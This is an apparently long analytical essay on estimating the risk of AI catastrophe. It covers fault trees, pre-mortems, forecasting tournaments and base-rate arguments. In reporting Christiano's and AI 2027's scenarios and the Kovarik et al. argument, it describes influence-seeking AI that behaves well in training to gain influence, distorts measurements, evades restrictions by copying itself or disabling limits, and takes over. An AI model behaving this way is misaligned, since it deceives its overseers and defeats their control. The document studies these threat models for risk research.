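Fault trees work well for reactors because engineers can predict how most parts might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended ways and whose mistakes can be hard to recognize. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take, MITRE ATT&CK. No comparable catalogue exists for loss of control over AI, so every group that models it has to invent its own branches.

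Most current models also describe one likely attack on one assumed set of defences, whereas real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. A modeler could add those responses to the tree, but each would require more probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred to update models when important evidence arrives, such as the release of a much more capable AI, rather than only on fixed dates. If evidence keeps arriving as quickly as the cyber-range results did, this could mean several updates a year, and the participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

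Because no tree covers every scenario, the workshop's participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that the risk is too high, but not that a system is safe. Adding detail doesn't reliably solve this, since a more detailed tree needs more estimates and can look more accurate than the data justify. The usual assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful, since an AI model that gets better at one step of an attack will probably get better at others.

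Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two trees might produce estimates of expected damage that differ by a factor of ten and still rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage they would prevent, which may be enough for a decision. The matching ranking is reassuring only if the trees don't leave out the same branches.

The hardest problem is checking whether a risk model is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Modelers can still test individual branches. For example, if a tree assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing some difficult step, researchers can test that assumption with an uplift study, which measures how much better novices do at a task when they have access to an AI system.

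## Pre-mortems and detailed failure stories

An uplift study can test a branch of a tree only after somebody has drawn it. In a pre-mortem, a group looks for missing branches by supposing that a plan has already failed and explaining why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommends this exercise to companies starting a project. Two of the best-known stories about AI catastrophes can also help find missing branches.

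### Klein's procedure

The exercise comes after the team has heard the plan, and it has four steps:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, especially ones they would normally keep quiet about to avoid friction.
3. Each person, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, and they keep going until they have recorded them all.
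4. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein describes a session about software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long earlier kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops in the field, so it would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers already had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the project succeeded. The software had always needed to run quickly on those laptops, but nobody had listed this as a necessary condition.

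Someone working through a list like Carlsmith's starts from the present and asks at each step whether the next thing would happen. In a pre-mortem, the group takes the failure as certain and only has to work out what caused it. People also find it easier to speak up, because the leader has asked them to name weaknesses.

### Where the "30%" comes from

The only research Klein cites is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein instead says the study found that supposing an outcome has already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%, a figure other writers often repeat. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not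 assess the quality of the reasons, so they had no evidence that people identified them correctly.

A group that would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be crucial or worthless. The longer list is still useful for finding missing conditions, since the team can discard the bad reasons. Using it to estimate a probability is riskier, because people tend to judge an outcome more likely when they see more of its possible causes.

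Other experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students each use one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

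Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* (2020) found a similar effect among 53 students considering a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who worked alone lost about as much confidence as those who worked in groups, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

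Neither study checked whether the plan would have worked. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and students who imagined an excellent plan failing would probably have lost confidence in it too.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to measuring correctness. They put 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or pre-mortems, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario taken from a real project. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used scored its risks for creativity and plausibility, and checked whether it had found the serious problems the real project had missed. *The premortem* reports that the pre-mortem teams did better on both counts. This is the most encouraging result for threat modelers, although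 they have no past AI catastrophe to check their own lists of risks against.

Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams on a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, but few teams simplified their designs.

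People may also identify the wrong causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, but they tended to blame bad luck and other factors outside their control. Staff at an AI company who imagine their safety plan failing might likewise think of a reckless competitor before their own monitoring, which is a good reason to invite outsiders.

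### Two stories about AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a failure, as Klein does. He supposes that nobody has solved the problem of getting AI to try to do what people want, and describes in two parts what happens next.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to raise profits than to serve customers well. As AI gets better at such tasks, police forces suppress complaints and companies manipulate customers and regulators. People do get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. By the time they agree, human decisions may no longer have much influence on society's direction.

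In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. They perform well in training because doing so gains them influence, and they stay helpful until people depend so heavily on automated systems that they couldn't recover if many failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and people can't get rid of the systems that caused it.

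Both parts suggest additions to Carlsmith's list. His fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, but in the first part of Christiano's story the systems distort the statistics that would reveal the damage, so it is unclear when anyone would say the premise had come true. In the second part, people can't keep essential services running without AI, a condition that Carlsmith doesn't list separately from his disempowerment premise. Researchers can investigate this condition without resolving any questions about the goals of future systems.

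In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell a much more detailed story, with dates, invented companies and figures for computing power. (Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report.) They wrote it forwards, one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the "race" ending, a superintelligent AI kills humanity in 2030. The "slowdown" ending starts from roughly the same premises but is more hopeful. A reader can use the race ending as a pre-mortem by taking it as given and asking what allowed it to happen, although Klein's teams work differently.

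Kokotajlo and colleagues say that telling the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Scott Alexander, a co-author, gives an example in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he says he came to expect that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. The cyber-range results of 2026 fit this expectation.

### Too vague or too detailed

People who write about AI catastrophes are criticized both for leaving out details and for including them. Critics say that accounts without details give them nothing to assess. Reece (2026) quotes the writer Andrew Sharp, who calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable". But a detailed story is very unlikely to come true exactly as told. If it has 20 details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is about 1.2%.

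Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately wrote a detailed story, even though it meant "depicting one of many possible futures". Many readers still took it as a firm prediction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes it as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would be an 85% chance that AGI would not arrive that year.

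A detailed failure story can mislead readers into judging the whole danger by one version of it. Because of the conjunction fallacy, some readers find the story more believable as it gains detail. Others dismiss the danger altogether because one detail seems absurd to them.

Christiano acknowledges the problem: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." He expects, more generally, that things will go badly if training regularly produces systems that seek influence and people can't weed them out. The war or cyberattack is only an illustration. Alexander similarly credits the separate forecasts published with *AI 2027*, on subjects such as computing power and AI goals, with turning it from a "cool story" into research. Another option is to offer several stories at once. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman,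 2025) classifies examples in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans.

### Kaveh's missing physical steps

Even a detailed story can be vague about the most important steps. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios use tens of thousands of words to describe how AI becomes superintelligent and misaligned, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh thinks this emphasis should be reversed and uses *AI 2027* as the main example. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a passage from *AI 2027* that goes from the release of biological weapons to the hunt for the last survivors in two sentences.

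Kaveh thinks the writers are treating the physical world like a computer to hack, or a chessboard. A chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing which moves the opponent will make. But however smart it was, an AI that wanted to replace human civilization would still have to move enormous amounts of material around the world, which takes a long time, and prepare a simultaneous attack on every continent without anyone noticing.

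This is a fair criticism of the story, and the kind a pre-mortem is supposed to produce. Kaveh has named conditions (materials, time, secrecy) that need their own probabilities. A critic would have found this harder with a story in which AI just takes over somehow.

The usual reply is that refuting one story doesn't refute the class of stories it illustrates. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on LessWrong, suggested that a superintelligence might not need a biological weapon because it could persuade people to let it build wherever it wanted. One of the scenario's authors answered, "Yeah that all seems plausible as well," so their argument evidently didn't depend on the weapon.

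How much the reply "then it would find another way" helps depends on what the critic has refuted. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, and a fifth of that comes from stories with a secret biological attack. Ruling out such attacks would lower the risk to 8%, or by less if an AI that couldn't use this route would try another. But if Kaveh could show that no AI could secretly prepare any worldwide attack, and four-fifths of the 10% depended on such preparation, the risk would fall to 2%. A defender who disagreed would have to name a route that doesn't need secrecy, because giving the same reply to every objection makes the story vague again.

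Persuading people to cooperate is one such route, since an AI that builds openly and with permission has much less to hide. Kaveh's point about moving materials is also a stronger argument against extinction by 2030 than against extinction at any time, because a slow process can still finish. In Kaveh's own summary of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people when they get in the way of its factories and solar panels. By then it may control so much that humanity would have lost its future even if everyone survived, so the scenario might still be an existential catastrophe without the attack.

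### Routes that aren't required stages

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) try to describe the possible routes without committing to one story. Their method, which they call failure-mode analysis, starts from four kinds of cause: misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures inside organizations, and competition that leads to careless deployment.

They give an illustrative seven-step sequence for a sudden disaster: AI does something hazardous, this has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the result is permanent. But a route can start partway along, and some steps can happen together. Multiplying the probabilities of all seven steps would underestimate the total risk, because not every route includes all of them. Gradual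 disempowerment, for instance, needs no disaster. People hand important decisions to AI, lose their influence over where society is going, and eventually have no realistic way to get it back.

Sienicki and Sienicki are equally cautious about the properties of a dangerous AI. They discuss capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but say these are not a checklist. A system with hardly any autonomy could still help a person do great harm.

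They express the total risk as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment if the catastrophe happens. They give no numbers, but invented ones show how the formula works. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, Q is 95%, and there is a 2% chance that one of those three outcomes occurs without the catastrophe. The total risk of those outcomes is then 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. An argument that people are very hard to wipe out might raise Q to 99%, but the total would fall only to 2.1%.

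Sienicki and Sienicki agree with much of what Kaveh says about extinction. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that could wreck every major institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki don't suggest one because they deliberately leave out methods of causing harm. This precaution is sensible, but it limits how well anyone can answer Kaveh in public, because a more convincing description of the physical steps might also be more useful to someone who wanted to carry them out.

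### From causes to probabilities

However good a failure story is, it can't show how likely the failure is. Imagine two AI companies that each have a plan for keeping their systems under control. In 1,000 possible futures, one company's plan fails 500 times and the other's fails 5 times. In both cases, 60% of the failures happen because the monitoring misses a warning sign. If the two companies hold pre-mortems, both teams should name missed warnings as the main cause, and their lists might be identical. But

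P(failure through missed warnings) = P(failure) × P(missed warnings | failure)

is 30% for one company and 0.3% for the other. A pre-mortem can help with the last factor. It can't help with P(failure), because the leader set that to 100% at the start.

To get a probability, the companies have to turn the cause back into conditions and estimate how often the monitoring would miss a warning and how often a missed warning would lead to disaster. They can test the first by planting fake warnings and counting how many the monitoring misses. The second is harder to test, but they now know they need to ask about it.

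Because imagining failure lowers people's confidence whether or not the plan is good, forecasters should write down a probability before they start and change it afterwards only for causes they hadn't already considered. They can also imagine success and explain it. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, students who did this ended up more confident than those who imagined failure, so a forecaster who tries only one exercise may just be shifting their estimate toward the outcome they imagined. *AI 2027* has an ending of each kind. A reader can find where the two endings diverge, work out which conditions differ, and estimate how likely those conditions are.

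## Dismissing a threat because it has no precedent

Some people see no need to estimate the conditions for an AI catastrophe because nothing like one has ever happened. Base-rate dismissal means rejecting a threat mainly for this reason. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to.

The argument usually runs like this:

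1. Nothing like this has happened before.
2. People have often predicted such disasters, and the predictions have usually failed.
3. So the probability is very low.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated premise that the past cases resemble this one closely enough for their frequency to apply to it.

### What the argument gets right

Base rates are often a better guide than a persuasive story. A driver who wants to know the chance of having an accident this year should start with the accident statistics, however careful they feel. Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument that disaster is coming should likewise ask how often similar arguments have been right, since the people who believed the earlier ones couldn't find the flaws either.

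Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own report. He worried that it described "a very specific way things could go", and most specific pictures of the world decades ahead turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to start from a low probability. The mistake in base-rate dismissal is to stop there, because evidence can still raise the probability a long way. Suppose someone starts at 0.1% and then learns something that is 50 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:999 to 50:999, which is a probability of about 4.8%.

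### Laplace's rule

The starting point is itself hard to choose. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that gives a probability even to something that has never happened. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is

1/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p every year, and that before anyone looks at the record, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each quiet year makes the high values of p less plausible. The average of the values, with each one weighted by its plausibility after n quiet years, is

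∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). These are the results for three ways of counting the quiet years before an AI catastrophe:

| Years that count | n | Chance next year | Chance in the next 74 years (to 2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which humans have existed | 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
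| Years in which electronic computers have existed | 80 | 1.2% | 48% |
| Years in which AI could have overpowered humanity | 0 | 50% | 99% |

Counting years from the start of computing gives a probability of catastrophe next year almost 4,000 times as high as counting from the start of humanity, although neither period includes a catastrophe. So "it has never happened" doesn't determine a probability until someone decides which years to count.

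Neither the 48% nor the 99% is credible. Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance in its first year, which would have been an implausible forecast for computers in 1946. An analyst can avoid this by assuming from the start that small values of p are more likely, but with so short a record, the answer then depends mostly on that assumption.

Pessimists can also choose a reference class that supports their view. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees puts AI in the class of cases where a more capable species arrives and the less capable one loses control of its future. An optimist can respond with the class of new technologies that frightened people but turned out fine. AI resembles both classes in some way, and no formula determines which resemblance matters more.

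The failed predictions in step 2 have the same problem. If someone counts 100 predictions of catastrophe and all of them failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 1%, which is low but not negligible when everyone's life is at stake. Predictions of human extinction are also an odd reference class, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Anyone who checks the record will find only failures, whether the past risk was large or small. People do survive to record lesser disasters, and some predictions of those, such as warnings about a pandemic, have come true.

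### Years when the cause was absent

The figure from the age of humanity is reasonable for dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They were around for all 300,000 years, so humanity's survival is evidence of how likely they are to wipe people out in a given year. It isn't evidence about the risk from advanced AI, which wasn't around during that time.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

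odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | dangerous) / P(evidence | harmless)

Whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, it was certain that no AI would destroy humanity before computers existed. This evidence has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so it doesn't change the odds that advanced AI is dangerous. In the same way, a person who has never eaten a peanut can't rule out a peanut allergy by pointing to 10,000 days without a reaction.

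The 80 years of computing are a little more informative. Software has crashed, spread viruses and caused sudden falls in stock prices, and civilization has survived. If the danger rises smoothly with capability, each uneventful year with stronger systems is a reason to worry less about slightly stronger ones. The record is less reassuring if AI becomes dangerous only once it can defeat people, as Doomimir argued in the LessWrong dialogue, because the years would be uneventful right up to that point.

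Knowledge of the conditions can outweigh any base rate. On 1 August 1945 nobody had ever destroyed a city with a single bomb. Someone who knew only the history of warfare would have thought it very unlikely to happen within a week. A physicist who had watched the Trinity test two weeks earlier knew that the bomb worked, and that the government which owned it was at war. (The example says nothing about how often new dangers turn out to be real, since anybody can pick a famous one afterwards.)

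### What people mean by "the outside view"

People who dismiss a threat this way often say they are taking the outside view. Psychologists introduced the phrase for estimates that start from a reference class instead of the details of the case. Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith's premises some of their highest probabilities, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the phrase.

He objects to how broadly people use the phrase "the outside view," not to reference classes themselves. The phrase now also covers other methods, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts or common opinion, correcting for one's own biases, and distrusting whatever sounds weird. Studies of forecasting support using reference classes on questions with plenty of past cases. People who call some other method "the outside view" claim that support without justification.

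Kokotajlo would rather people named the method they are using than called it "the outside view". "The outside view is that AI won't take over" might mean that takeovers are rare in some reference class, that most experts don't expect one, or that the idea sounds like science fiction. Depending on which is meant, one could reply by proposing another reference class, asking which experts and what they know, or pointing out that many true things once sounded like science fiction.

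The phrase "outside view" also hides conflicts between the methods it covers. Extending the record of no AI catastrophes suggests that next year will be safe, but extending the growth in AI capabilities suggests that systems will outperform people at more and more tasks, which is one of the conditions for a catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament to find out what happens when people who start from base rates meet people who study the threats. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them on AI. (Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's premises was a separate project.)

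Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the institute merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants could change their forecasts and had to explain them, and their teammates voted on cash prizes for the most useful explanations.

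Hadshar and the institute published the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" that it leaves fewer than 5,000 alive:

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
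| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%. Laplace's rule, applied to the 300,000 years of human history, gives 0.03% for the same period, and longer records of asteroid impacts justify a lower figure. The two groups therefore agreed when they had a base rate to work from, but not when they had to judge something new. Their agreement on natural causes is also evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every danger.

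Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' low figure. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI exists by 2070, while the experts gave 6%. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives.

Some superforecasters argued from precedent. One team's summary called the event very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", and others pointed to failed predictions about AI by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and other enthusiasts. But many of the arguments were about particular conditions. One was that to cause extinction, an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it, including the two million who live in the Sahara and the perhaps ten thousand who belong to tribes with no outside contact. This is a serious argument about extinction that doesn't depend on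 precedent, but it is much weaker as an argument about existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's broader sense.

### A few comparisons and a 600,000-fold change

The institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

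Comparisons like these can help. When Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that a given person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, she said less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about one in 50,000. But she knew that stings and lightning are similar kinds of danger, and roughly how they compare. The people in the survey had no such knowledge about AI. When the institute removed the least probable events from the list, several people picked the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only "very unlikely".

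The institute hasn't repeated this experiment with experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities and would probably change their answers less. Still, the way people use percentages may partly explain a survey answer of 2%, and the choice of events on a list may partly explain an answer of one in 30 million.

### Four months of argument

During the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on even this partial convergence, because news during those months might have caused it and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

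Participants complained about the quality of the debate. One, whom the institute had classed as a superforecaster, recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one teammate believed humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world. Another thought that most of the people worried about AI had a superficial grasp of machine learning. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent, but said others sounded like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert cited the estimates in a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinions and not evidence.

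Karger answers the complaint by saying that critics can always ask for more engagement, and that this tournament had more of it than earlier studies. In a later, smaller project, sceptics and worried forecasters spent far more time together but ended with little more agreement, so limited engagement probably isn't the main reason they disagree.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation. People weighing the evidence impartially should have moved toward each other, but people looking for confirmation of what they already believe would not, especially on questions about 2100, where they will never be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried other people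 were.

The overestimate is good evidence of bias, but the contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts isn't, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems much stronger than today's should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very hard to distinguish a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve.

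### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By September 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how people did. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

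| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes have an obvious common cause, since language models improved faster than people expected at nearly everything. Together they therefore favour the experts' view more strongly than any single row does, but by far less than 65 to 1.

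The experts were less successful on green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

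Another result gives some support to relying on base rates. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting little change works well for most questions over three years, but a forecaster who always does so would miss the rare event that matters most.

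Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with people's estimates of each long-term risk, including extinction. Superforecasters' track record therefore doesn't prove that their 0.38% is nearer the truth than the experts' 3%, and the experts' better results on AI benchmarks don't establish the 3%. But 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

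The tournament also measured skill on long-range questions by rewarding people for predicting the other participants' answers. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. This might mean that better forecasters worry less, but the top fifth of experts was just five people, and Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

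### Too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more careful conclusion from the lack of precedent in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that nobody has an estimate good enough for governments to act on, but they don't claim that the risk is low. They call the existing numbers a product of "pseudo-quantification".

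Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to use past frequencies, as an insurer does, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path, but no such theory covers AI and the societies that use it. The third is to rely on people's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure how good it is for rare or unique events.

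A simple calculation supports their last point. Suppose each of 38 independent events has a true probability of 2%, and one forecaster says 2% every time while another says 0%. There is a 46% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% scores better. A record like the tournament's can show that someone is good at ordinary questions, but it can hardly distinguish people who estimate small probabilities well from people who treat them as zero.

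Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they remark that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasions. The comparison depends on putting AI and alien invasions in the same reference class. Several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, whereas no one is known to be preparing an alien invasion. The companies' efforts give governments evidence about the necessary conditions for an AI threat, even if they can't turn it into a precise probability.

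Governments can't avoid judging the risk either, since doing nothing also implies a judgment about its size. Suppose a precaution would cost 0.01% of what a catastrophe would destroy, and would remove a tenth of the risk. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would justify it, and governments wouldn't need to know which estimate is more accurate. If the precaution cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1%, and the decision would depend on which estimate is more accurate.

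Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this, because they recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters and experts in the tournament would both give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 divided among the different threats, which suggests that such agreement is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they argue that strict limits on AI would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower it.

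### A risk that scientists might not be able to see

Another reply to a claim without precedent is to ask for a scientific model of it. In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need. They study the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, but take no position on whether it is true.

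The argument they examine has AND and OR gates, like a fault tree. It requires four conditions to hold together: people can't specify their values perfectly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, enough disruption of this kind would kill everyone, and the AI can get around any restrictions. Any one of several routes would satisfy the last condition. The AI could work through people or institutions, copy itself or build tools, disable the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

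A model can test this argument only if it is able to represent each step. Kovarik and colleagues derive five conditions, all necessary and not claimed to be sufficient:

- The modelers must have tried to describe the real phenomenon at least roughly. Chess is a fine model of chess but a bad one of medieval war.
- Things people care about can't be basic elements of the model. If the AI has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
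- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcome must stand for human extinction. A perfect simulation of the world without any people in it would fail.
- At least one of the four ways around restrictions must be possible. For example, the limits on the AI could be physical parts of its world that it can tamper with.

These are conditions for an informative model, and a catastrophe could happen whether or not any model met them. Each one makes a model more complicated. A rigorous proof would also require experts to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for some kinds of poker but not for anything resembling the real world. A model simple enough to solve will therefore tend to leave out the disputed steps.

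Experiments can't easily fill the gap, because nobody should test the hypothesis directly, and even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real. But the problem is narrower than the subtitle suggests. Kovarik and colleagues consider one argument about an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and they grant that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Their conditions also don't apply to terrorists using AI or to people gradually handing over control.

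Some people treat the lack of a scientific demonstration of a threat as a sign of safety. How much it should reassure them depends on how likely scientists were to demonstrate the threat by now if it were real. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that the threat is real, and assumes that scientists would never "find" a threat that didn't exist. If scientists had a 90% chance of demonstrating a real threat by now, their failure to do so lowers the probability to about 1%. If they had only a 5% chance, it lowers the probability to 9.5%. Anyone who dismisses the threat because nobody has demonstrated it therefore has to explain why somebody would have done so by now.

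## What to conclude when some conditions are met

Carlsmith's 5% estimate dates from 2021. His first two premises were that building APS systems (highly capable AI that plans and understands what power would let it do) would become possible and affordable, and that there would be strong incentives to build them. Many people would now say that both have come true. If they are right, the estimate is out of date even for a reader who still agrees with all of Carlsmith's 2021 views.

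### Granting the first two premises

Carlsmith gave these premises 65% and 80%, which multiply to 52%. Someone who grants both can drop them and multiply the other four:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%

Dividing his rounded 5% by 52% gives 9.6%. The risk nearly doubles only because the calculation now excludes futures in which either of the first two premises fails. The estimates of how hard alignment is and what a misaligned system would do have not changed.

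Granting the same two premises affects other people's estimates very differently:

| Forecaster | First two premises together | Original product | Product once both are granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 44% | 63% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Wallace | 8% | 1.7% | 21% |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 72% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

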